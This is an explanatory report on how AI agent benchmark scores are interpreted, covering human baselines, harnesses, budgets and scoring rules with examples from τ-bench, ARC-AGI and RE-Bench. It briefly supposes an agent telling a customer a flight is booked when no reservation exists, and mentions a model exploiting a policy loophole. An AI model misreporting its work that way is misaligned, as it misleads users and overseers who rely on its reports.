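# Human and standard-framework baselines for AI agent evaluations

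## What an agent's score measures, and why it needs a reference point

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Given a goal, such as fixing a bug or rebooking a flight, the agent runs commands, reads the results and continues until it finishes or reaches a set limit. To benchmark an agent, developers and outside researchers put together a set of tasks (a task suite), let the agent attempt each one, and report the success rate, the share of attempts counted as solved under the suite's scoring rule. Leaderboards rank models by this rate, and companies publish it when they release a new model.

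A success rate of 40% is hard to interpret on its own. An agent could get it on projects that would each take an engineer a day, or on tasks that a trainee finishes in a minute. Two comparisons matter most for agents. One is with the measured performance of people on the same tasks, known as a human baseline. The other is with the performance of other models run in the same unchanged agent software, known as a standard harness.

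### One run, from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. It is a good example because each part of the test is easy to see.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a *task* as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. If a customer wants to change a flight, for example, the task includes the customer's wishes, the airline's policy rules, and a record of how the airline's database should look at the end. The *environment* is everything the agent can act on or talk to. In this example, it includes the database, the tools for searching and editing it, and the customer, played by a second language model.

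The *model* only produces text. The *harness* is the software that turns this text into action. At each step, it assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of tools and the conversation so far. After the model replies, the harness determines whether the reply is a message to the customer or a tool request, runs any requested tool, adds the result to the record and starts the next step. It also determines how to handle malformed requests, how to shorten a record that has grown too long, and when to stop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, class all of these as harness decisions. Other writers call the same software a scaffold or an agent framework. Anthropic distinguishes it from the *evaluation harness*, the infrastructure that assigns tasks, records the steps and grades the results.

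The *budget* limits the number of steps in an attempt, the amount of text the model may read and write, the time, or the money spent. Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before they answer. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the costs of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of real bug reports from open-source software, and found that they ranged from $0.08 to $32 per task, depending on the model and the harness.

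When the conversation ends, the *scoring rule* decides whether the attempt succeeded. τ-bench's rule compares the final state of the database with the goal state. This is stricter than reading the conversation, since an agent can tell the customer that the flight is booked when no reservation exists. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench partly because nobody has to judge whether the agent did well. A strict rule can still be wrong about a particular case. Anthropic describes how its model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task in the successor suite, τ²-bench, after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the suite's designers had planned for.

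The last step is averaging. Models vary from run to run, so careful evaluators make several attempts at each task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, made about eight per task, and gave less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones so that no family would dominate the average. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a suite of 75 healthcare tasks, keeps one scored attempt per task. The score also depends on how the attempts are combined. If an agent succeeds at a task on 75% of attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts (*pass@3*) is about 98%, while the chance that it succeeds all three times (*pass^3*) is about 42%. Pass@3 is useful to someone who can check the results and keep the good one, but pass^3 matters more to an airline, which needs the agent to succeed every time. Yao and colleagues introduced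 the all-attempts measure to find out how reliably an agent behaves over repeated attempts. On the shop tasks, even the best agents of 2024 had a pass^8, the rate of succeeding eight times out of eight, below 25%.

### The argument for reference points

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write a score as S(m, c, j), a function of the model m, the harness c and the scoring rule j. The walk through τ-bench suggests adding the tasks and the budget. Leaderboards mostly print the score next to the name of the model, which invites readers to treat it as a fact about the model alone. The case against reading it this way, and for finding a reference point, goes as follows:

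1. A success rate depends on which tasks the suite's designers chose.
2. It depends on the harness and the budget.
3. Its unit is a share of the suite, and this unit refers to nothing outside the suite.
4. So nobody can work out from a success rate alone what the agent can do.

The choice of tasks has the largest effect on the score. In an invented example, agent A solves 92% of tasks that take a person five minutes and 20% of tasks that take a person four hours. On a suite of 90% short tasks and 10% long ones, its expected score is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 85%. On a suite with those proportions reversed, the same agent's expected score is about 27%. A second agent, B, solves slightly more of the short tasks and half as many of the long ones.

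| | Five-minute tasks | Four-hour tasks | Suite with 90% short tasks | Suite with 90% long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 92% | 20% | 84.8% | 27.2% |
| Agent B | 94% | 10% | 85.6% | 18.4% |

B scores higher on the suite of mostly short tasks, but a reader of that leaderboard couldn't tell that A is twice as likely to finish half a day's work.

A task that every agent passes doesn't help tell agents apart, so *HealthAgentBench* leaves out every category in which all the agents in a trial sweep passed every task. Kwa and colleagues note that benchmark designers often go further and select tasks that current models fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, was built this way. These filters lower scores, so part of the gap between a new suite's top score and 100% comes from how the designers chose the tasks, and a low score at launch is weak evidence that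 models are bad at that kind of work.

When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran the same model in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by as much as 0.267. The budget also affects the score, because an agent that has to stop after ten steps cannot finish a job that needs thirty.

Percentage scores from different test suites are not a common unit, because the useful part of the scale varies between suites. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives figures for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once the standard test for language models. Random guessing earns 25% on it, so GPT-2's score of 32.4% in 2020 was little better than chance. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers every sound question correctly scores only about 93%. The useful range is therefore 25% to 93%, and other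 suites have other ranges. There is also no standard way to convert scores between suites. Lee points out that everyone knows Humanity's Last Exam is harder than MMLU, but nobody can easily say how much harder. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this prevents a long-term trend line, because models master each test soon after it appears and a harder test with incomparable scores replaces it.

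A person who reads all the tasks in a suite learns a good deal from a score of 40% because they already have a reference point. They know from experience how hard the tasks are and who can usually do them, so they compare the agent with people, informally and from memory.

### What to compare a score with

At least five things can serve as a reference point, and they answer different questions.

| Reference point | The question it answers | What it leaves open |
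|---|---|---|
| A trivial or random agent | Does passing these tasks take any ability at all? | How much ability a better score reflects |
| An earlier model | Has this line of models improved on these tasks? | Whether old or new is good enough for anything |
| Other models in a standard harness | Which model does better with the same software around it? | How each would do with software built for it |
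| People | How hard are these tasks for people of a stated skill, under stated conditions? | Whether actual jobs resemble the tasks |
| A real-world outcome | Did the agent's work achieve what somebody wanted it for? | Which part of the agent or its setting deserves the credit |

A trivial agent costs almost nothing to run and can overturn a result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, had scored 35%, which had looked like modest competence without that comparison. Some of the simulated customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome in these cases is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes.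 Those tasks lacked *task validity*, meaning that an agent could pass them without the ability they were supposed to test.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found something similar in their benchmark ComtradeBench, where agents have to download trade records page by page from an unreliable data service and clean them up. Two frontier models from different companies each averaged 97.5 points out of 100, which would have looked excellent if a simple script with no language model had not scored 96.8. The harness did all the hard parts (retrying after faults, removing duplicates, submitting the result) whichever model it ran. The scoring rule checked the form of the submission but not the records themselves, so an invented set of records earned as much as the correct one. The researchers then left the hard parts to the models and scored the records against the truth. Eight models that had been indistinguishable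 under the original setup now scored between 0.000 and 0.974.

Most developers routinely compare a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic recommends keeping a set of tasks that the agent already passes nearly every time and running it after each change, because a drop in the score is a sign that something broke. These comparisons are sound only if the rest of the setup stays the same. *HealthAgentBench* ran three OpenAI models in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and three Anthropic models in Anthropic's, Claude Code. A gain from one OpenAI model to the next is therefore reasonable evidence of a better model, but a gap between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic one could come from either the model or the harness. A standard harness is meant to remove that ambiguity, though it can suit one model better than another.

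Comparing a model with people is different from measuring real-world outcomes, though a score "above human level" is easily read as a claim about usefulness. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models had overtaken people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. The comparison was presumably accurate for the questions on the test, but it didn't extend to the reading that people do at work. Only the outcomes of actual use could have shown whether it did. Benchmarks exist because those outcomes are slow to collect and hard to repeat with a different model.

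### "Ranking the models is enough"

A benchmark score may be useful even if nobody knows what 40% means, as long as the better model gets the higher score. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, supports this view. It reviews the history of image recognition and finds that model rankings on one dataset carried over to others to a surprising degree, while accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar datasets. On this account, rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, and the scores themselves are incidental.

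Ndzomga found much the same for agents. He picked a subset of tasks from each of eight agent benchmarks and checked how well results on the subset predicted results on the whole benchmark. The predicted order of the agents stayed close to the true order in every kind of test he tried (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). Predictions of the actual scores worsened much more in harder tests. They accounted for 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest test, but 65% when the agents used a harness that had not been used to choose the tasks.

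The objection mostly holds for someone who will certainly use one of five agents and wants the best of them. It has two limits, and the more basic one is that a ranking doesn't show how good any of the agents is. All five may be too poor to use, or all five may be good enough. Questions such as "can any current agent carry out a cyberattack unaided?" or "is this agent ready to handle refunds?" are about how capable an agent is, so we can't answer them from a ranking alone.

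The other limit is that a reliable ranking of agents may not be a reliable ranking of the models they use. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in agent scores into the part that reflects lasting differences between the things compared and the part that comes from the particular tasks and harnesses. Its reliability figure is the lasting part divided by the sum of the two, so it runs from 0 to 1. Across nine benchmarks, rankings of complete agents, each a model with a given harness, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying models, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. These results fit with Ndzomga's, because he too ranked complete agents. But they rule out the common step from "this agent came first" to "this model is the best". With the harnesses in use, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability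 of a model ranking by less than 0.1.

Changing the mix of tasks can also reorder agents, as happened with A and B above. According to the same Max Planck article, the old stability doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many different tasks. On some popular benchmarks of this kind, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models.

### "A statistical scale can do without people"

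A more sophisticated reply is that one can build a proper scale of ability out of the benchmark results themselves. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and it borrows its statistics from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

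expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability exceeds difficulty. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A computer searches for the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (α) that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Because many models have taken several of the benchmarks, the fit can estimate the gap in capability between two models that have never taken the same one.

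The index addresses part of the problem by providing a long trend line that no single benchmark can offer and letting people examine whether progress has sped up. For these purposes the objection holds, and human baselines would add little.

A point on Epoch AI's scale doesn't correspond to any real task. Capability (C) and difficulty (D) enter the formula only through their difference, C − D, so adding 100 to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. The data therefore cannot fix either the zero or the size of a point, and Epoch sets both by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch tells users that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves" and that only comparisons between models carry information. A value can be converted back into expected scores on particular benchmarks,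 but each of those scores is again a percentage of a suite.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had this difficulty explaining their own numbers in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index. They suggest comparisons with familiar models, so that a version of OpenAI's o1-mini is half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4, but they concede that intuitions about such jumps are vague. They also suggest translating capability into a time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. The two measures agreed well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). It seems telling that they explained a scale built without human data by translating it into one based on how long people take. Kwa and colleagues, who produced those time horizons, use a formula of the same shape, but with measured human time where Epoch uses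 a difficulty estimated from the models' own results.

A scale built from model results also depends on which models and benchmarks went into it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) criticizes all such methods for this and adds that the quantities they extract are hard to interpret. Epoch reports that ECI scores change little when the index is refitted. Estimates are also less precise when they rely on scores near the top of a benchmark. Using a simplified version of the index, *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* calculates that one informative score can determine a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% on a nearly saturated benchmark leaves an uncertainty of about 4 points.

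*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) adds people as extra test-takers to the same scale as AI models. This doesn't work well on a single axis, because most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single order of difficulty fits both groups, so the researchers had to leave eight benchmarks that people find easy out of their one-axis version. A four-axis version predicted scores better, but only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and four of its ten runs put the human groups in different places on the axis for agent tasks. The researchers say better human baselines would be the best way to narrow the results.

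### "A deployer needs only the success rate on its own work"

A company that wants an agent for its support desk may not care how people or other models perform on someone else's tasks, and it can assemble its own. Anthropic advises product teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures in the bug tracker and support queue.

This is the strongest of the three objections because it removes most of the argument's premises. The company uses its own tasks and harness, and the unit of the score now refers to requests from its customers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues observe that people read agent scores as facts about a model, the progress of the field, or a particular deployed agent, and they argue that only the last reading is well defined. Hardy and colleagues' finding that benchmarks rank complete agents reliably also supports this view.

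Fifty tasks give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If the agent solves 35 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 57% to 83%. Tasks drawn from past failures are also not a random sample of the agent's work. They are excellent for checking whether a change fixed anything, which is the use Anthropic recommends, but the agent will probably succeed less often on them than on ordinary requests. To measure its success rate on ordinary requests, a company has to sample tasks from those requests.

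An agent's score also needs a reference point because people use it to make decisions. If an agent settles 70% of support requests, whether to use it depends on how many of the same requests the support staff settle, how long they take, and the consequences of a wrong answer from either. A manager who has run the support desk for years knows these things without a study. A regulator deciding which agents need safeguards, or a researcher asking how much skilled work agents could take over, has no queue of requests to test on and no staff whose results are already familiar, so someone has to measure how well people do.

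## Human baselines: who is tested, and under what conditions

A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people, whom researchers call baseliners, on the same tasks as the AI agent and under stated conditions. Much of what is cited as human performance doesn't meet this definition. A designer's guess that an engineer would pass most of a suite is not a measurement, and "humans score 90%" doesn't describe the group tested. A score also means little if nobody recorded how long people had, whether they could search the web, or how many tries they got.

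### Four things called "human level"

Even a well-documented test of people can yield several human levels. In an invented example, three people attempt the same five tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | solved | solved | solved | failed | failed | 60% |
| Ben | solved | solved | failed | solved | failed | 60% |
| Carla | solved | failed | failed | failed | solved | 40% |

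The average score is 53%, the best is 60%, and together the three people solve 100% of the tasks. An agent that solves three of the five is above the average, level with the best person and far behind the group. In published work, "human level" can mean any of these:

- The average person: the mean success rate of people from the general public.
- The average expert: the same mean, but for people with a stated qualification or job.
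- The best person: the highest success rate that any one person reached on the suite.
- The pooled group: the share of tasks that at least one person solved. Some designers require two solvers, which would cut the pooled score in the example from 100% to 40%.

Testing more people makes the average score more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The best score and the pooled score tend to rise with the size of the group, because each added person may get the highest score or solve a task that no one else solved. A report of either the best or the pooled score therefore has to include the number of people tested.

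ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019, has several human baselines. In each puzzle the test-taker sees a few grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who tried the hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten people recruited online tried each task, and 98.8% of the public tasks were solved by at least one person. The average participant solved 76% of the training tasks and 64% of the evaluation tasks they tried. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on a hidden set, and Chollet and colleagues write that it passed "the nominal human baseline". That is fair if the baseline is the online average, but the two original testers scored about ten points higher than o3.

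According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models beat the average of human experts on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions. Chemists specialize and presumably do much worse outside their own field, so a model can beat the average chemist on a broad exam and still lose to a specialist on questions in her own field.

### ARC-AGI-2: an average of about 60% and a pooled score of 100%

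For the harder sequel, ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation tested 407 people in person. Each worked alone at a computer for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150, plus $5 per task solved. About nine or ten people tried each task. The foundation kept a task only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, and on this basis announced that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2.

An average of 60% is often quoted for the same test-takers. Chollet and colleagues give three averages, which differ in what they count. People succeeded in 62% of all 13,405 attempts, including those on puzzles the foundation later dropped. For the benchmark after selection, the success rate was 66% over all attempts and 75% when results are grouped by task. The foundation also put the tasks that most people found easy into the public training set, so the average on the evaluation sets, where it ranks models,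 is probably lower than 75%.

The same data support an average score of about 60% to 75% and a pooled score of 100%. Both are correct, but the pooled score is 100% because the selection rule removed every task with fewer than two solvers before the score was calculated. It doesn't show that any one person could solve every task. No participant took the whole test, and the average participant saw about 33 of the 1,848 test grids.

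The rule also admits tasks that most people fail. Suppose one person in five can solve a particular puzzle and nine people try it. The chance that nobody solves it is 0.8⁹, or 13%, and the chance that exactly one person does is 9 × 0.2 × 0.8⁸, or 30%. There is therefore a 56% chance that at least two people solve it and the puzzle enters the benchmark as something humans can do.

Comparing one model with a pool of people is also uneven, because pooling would help machines too. In the first ARC competition in 2020, the best program solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the programs together solved 49%. A model that scores 80% on ARC-AGI-2 has beaten the average test-taker by any of the three averages but has not matched the pool, and a report that gives only one of these facts will mislead readers. The pooled figure is still useful for checking the tasks, since a puzzle that two people solved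 independently probably has an answer that people can find.

### ARC-AGI-3: what "humans solve 100%" means

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a coloured grid, knows which actions are available, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation recruited 486 members of the public without selecting for any skill and tested them at a centre in San Francisco (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), though its web account of the study gives the number as 458. Sessions again lasted 90 minutes, and players received $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game solved. Staff asked players to stop after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off at 30. Each player had one attempt per game but could restart the current level.

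Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. "Humans solve 100%" means that every game passed this test. The figure pools results across players, as with ARC-AGI-2, and individual players did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of fourteen finished another. The public games are also easier than the hidden games that count for the leaderboard, so the completion rate on the hidden games is probably lower.

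Human results enter the score through the number of actions. For each level that an agent completes, let a be the number of actions it took and h the human baseline for that level. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The formula printed in the foundation's paper puts the square outside the bracket, which would allow level scores up to 132%. This report puts the square inside, because the paper's text gives a maximum of 115% and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, also has it inside.

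Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that completes the first four levels at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores 10/21, or 48%, for the game. If it uses twice as many actions as the baseline on those levels, it scores 12%. A further cap stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels with very fast play on the others.

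The human baseline h is the median action count among only those players who completed the level, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of players is even. In one public game, only two of twelve people completed the last level, so the baseline there is the higher of their two counts. A score of 100% therefore means completing every level of every game as efficiently as the typical person who succeeded. The typical participant fell short of this standard, since 58% of the public plays ended before the last level.

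The foundation first used the second-best player as its baseline, then switched to the median because one lucky early choice in a game could set a standard that good reasoning alone would not reach. At the same time, it raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, partly because models scored under 1% at launch in March 2026. Later models have scored far higher, though how much higher depends heavily on the harness, and the choice of baseline could matter more at those scores.

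### What a sound baseline requires

The ARC studies are unusually large and open. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. If the review is right, much of the evidence for the common claim that models are "super-human" is weak, even where the claim is true.

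To judge the studies, the researchers drew on the AI evaluation literature and on measurement theory, which examines whether a number measures what people take it to measure. They used these sources to develop a framework of recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline, then condensed it into a checklist. They used the checklist for the review and also offer it to researchers planning their own baselines.

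The main question in designing a human baseline is whom the result describes. ARC Prize calls its testers a "small uncontrolled panel", and people who can spend 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco are not a random sample of humanity. This would matter a great deal on a chemistry exam, but it may not matter much for ARC-AGI-2, because Chollet and colleagues found no clear relation between performance and occupation, programming skill or mathematical background.

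Paying people $5 per solution within a fixed session gives them a reason to abandon hard tasks for easy ones. The ARC Prize Foundation saw a few participants do this on ARC-AGI-3, rushing through many games, and excluded their sessions. Others may have given up a little early without being noticed. Such behaviour lowers the human baseline and makes agents look better.

Reports of human baselines should include the uncertainty, which is large when few people try each task. If two of ten people solve a game, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who could solve it is about 6% to 51%. This result is good evidence that the game is solvable, but it reveals very little about whether a typical person would solve it.

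*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives an idea of what such requirements look like in detail. It asks developers to report:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
- their results, with a reason if the summary statistic differs from the one used for the model
- what resources they had during the test
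- any differences between the human test and the AI test

ARC-AGI-3 would satisfy most of these criteria. Its claim that "Humans solve 100%" would probably need a justification under the second criterion, because the human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the model's score is its average efficiency.

### The conditions for people and agents

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) aimed to match conditions "as closely as practicable". In this benchmark, an agent has to build another agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, and neither had written the task.

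The most basic condition is that people and agents get the same instructions, because someone who knows more about what the task requires is doing a different task. In AppSci-Bench the initial brief is deliberately vague, and both people and agents can question a simulated client. People drew out 83% of the client's requirements and the best model 65%. Because both had the same chance to ask, this gap is part of what the benchmark measures. If the people had received the full requirements in writing, the gap would have been a flaw in the test.

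Tools and internet access can change a task just as much. A person or agent who can look up the published fix for a bug doesn't need to find the bug. AppSci-Bench's baseliners could not open the benchmark's own code repository, where they might have seen the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, people worked without outside tools, and the foundation gives models none on its official leaderboard. But the foundation can't check what a company runs on its own servers before returning an answer, so it partly has to trust companies not to add tools there.

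ARC Prize (2025) allowed both people and models two attempts per task on ARC-AGI-2. Equal limits can still leave the conditions unequal, because a person remembers the first attempt, while a new agent run has no record of earlier runs unless the harness provides one. Taking the best of several independent runs is closer to taking the best answer from several people, which measures pooled rather than individual performance.

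Whether people may use AI depends on what the comparison is for. An unaided baseline shows how hard a task is for people, while a baseline with AI shows whether an agent working alone can match the way people now work. Access to AI can change the baseline considerably. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir et al., 2026) reports a small randomized experiment in which people tried to reproduce the results of scientific papers, with or without an agent. Those with an agent were about twice as fast. The true speed-up is probably larger, because a fifth of the unaided attempts ran out of time.

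AppSci-Bench's human baseliners could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The agent they were compared with ran the same model in the researchers' own harness. The results are therefore closer to measuring what a person adds to Opus 4.8 than to comparing people with AI.

| Task | Weaker person | Stronger person | Agent, mean of three builds |
|---|---|---|---|
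| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarizing customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline support | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Customer-database questions | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank support | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The agent beats the average of the two people on three of the seven tasks (calls, slides and database questions), but the stronger person beats the agent on every task except slides. Comparing the agent with the better person instead of the average therefore changes the outcome on two tasks, and with only two people per task, adding a third could easily have changed more. The agent also had a small advantage because the researchers averaged three successful builds and excluded failed ones from this comparison.

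### How the time limit changes the result

RE-Bench is the best-known benchmark where the result depends on the time limit. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, released it in 2024. It has seven machine-learning research problems that require trial and error, and its scoring gives credit for partial progress, so more time can always bring a better score. This made it possible to compare agents with human experts at several time budgets.

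Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours in total. With eight hours, leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, scored between the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* Keeping the best of several runs by an agent improved its score, but not to the level of the top experts.

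In the first two hours, a person may still be reading the code while an agent has already tried several solutions. After that, people got more out of each additional hour than agents did. The same study could therefore be cited to claim that AI is four times better than experts at research engineering or only half as good, depending on the time limit.

These figures are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* has collected later runs from METR's logs and counts each as a success or a failure. OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in about 1% of its runs, GPT-5 in 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%. We can't compare these rates with the 2024 results, because they use a pass mark instead of partial credit and there are no human results at matching time budgets. They do show that the agents that fell behind at eight hours were far weaker than later ones. Only a new human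 baseline could show whether experts would still pull ahead at 32 hours.

### Whether conditions should be equal at all

Equal conditions may be the wrong goal, because people and agents are too different for the same conditions to be fair to both. In an hour, an agent can write and test far more code than a person can. It can also run as a hundred copies at once, but it may lose track of a long job. A person gets tired but remembers yesterday's work. Giving both the same hours, attempts or memory will therefore favor one of them.

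ARC Prize's own choices support the objection. For ARC-AGI-2, it added cost to its reports because it considered cost the most directly comparable measure of efficiency for people and AI. For ARC-AGI-3, it switched to counting actions in the game, which leaves out the reasoning a model does between them. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but they can give very different impressions. The o3 preview scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task. At the rates ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-2 testers, that would have bought around 2,000 human attempts at a single puzzle. Prices then fell so fast that cost comparisons soon went out of date. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 per task.

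The objection is right about resources, because people and machines can reasonably spend different amounts of time, money and computing power on the same task. It doesn't extend to information and scoring. What the test-taker knows about the goal and what counts as success define the task, so if either differs between people and machines, their scores come from different tests.

Which resources to match, if any, depends on the decision. Someone assessing whether an agent could help an attacker should let it work at full speed and in parallel, since an attacker would. A company choosing between staff and software probably cares most about the cost of an acceptable result. An evaluation that isn't meant to inform a single decision should report results at several budgets, as RE-Bench does. STREAM similarly asks developers to disclose the differences between the human and AI tests, but doesn't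 require them to remove every one.

If evaluators don't require equal resources, they can look at the results and then choose the budget that favours their conclusion, so they should fix the budgets before they run the test.

### Why few agent benchmarks have a human baseline

Srivastava and colleagues, citing Zhu and colleagues, note that agent benchmarks rarely include comparisons with people. The most obvious reason is money. The participation fees for ARC-AGI-3 alone must have come to at least about $56,000 (486 people at $115 or more), even though the median attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes and anyone could take part.

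Agent tasks often take hours and require specialists. If a suite has 100 tasks of eight hours each, and three experts at $100 an hour attempt every task, the baseline costs $240,000. Tasks in some recent suites average more than fifty hours of expert work, which would raise the cost to over $1.5 million. By comparison, the most expensive agent runs that Ndzomga collected cost $32 per task. AppSci-Bench used only two people per task, but even that could have required up to 56 hours of skilled work.

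People are also harder to reuse than agents. Someone who has seen a task can't attempt it fresh, so a team that changes a task needs new baseliners. Narrow specialities may have few qualified people, and some of the best are ruled out because they helped write the tasks.

A good human baseline can stay useful for years, however. A suite may need only one baseline for dozens of models run on the same tasks, and other researchers can reuse the data if it is public. ARC Prize has published step-by-step recordings of all 342 human plays on its public games. Baselines in which people may use AI will become outdated sooner, because AI assistants improve.

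STREAM asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to give another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgement of experts.

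## Standard agent frameworks: separating the model from the software around it

Because human baselines are expensive, most agent evaluations only rank models against each other. A standard harness makes the ranking fairer, since no model can rank higher because of better software, but the harness may still suit some models better than others.

### What the harness decides

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness's work into six jobs: presenting observations, managing the context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state and checking the work. Choices in any of these can change the score.

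The harness first builds the context, the text the model reads before each reply. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act, and a harness can keep this reasoning for later steps or discard it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded it after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work the game out again each turn.

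On long runs, the record outgrows the model's context, so the harness has to shorten it. The ARC-AGI-3 harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Both settings changed together, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

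The choice of tools also matters, and an agent with more tools does not always perform better. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that a search assistant called WarpGrep added about two percentage points on SWE-bench Pro, a suite of long software-engineering tasks. They also report that when the web company Vercel cut its agent from 15 tools to 2, the agent's success rate on the company's tasks rose from 80% to 100%.

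Before a tool can run, the harness has to parse the model's reply to identify which tool to run and with what inputs. The final answer also has to reach the scorer in a readable form. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes runs in which the scoring code rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR found these runs by reading transcripts and rescored them, but an evaluator who looked only at the totals would have attributed the failures to the agent.

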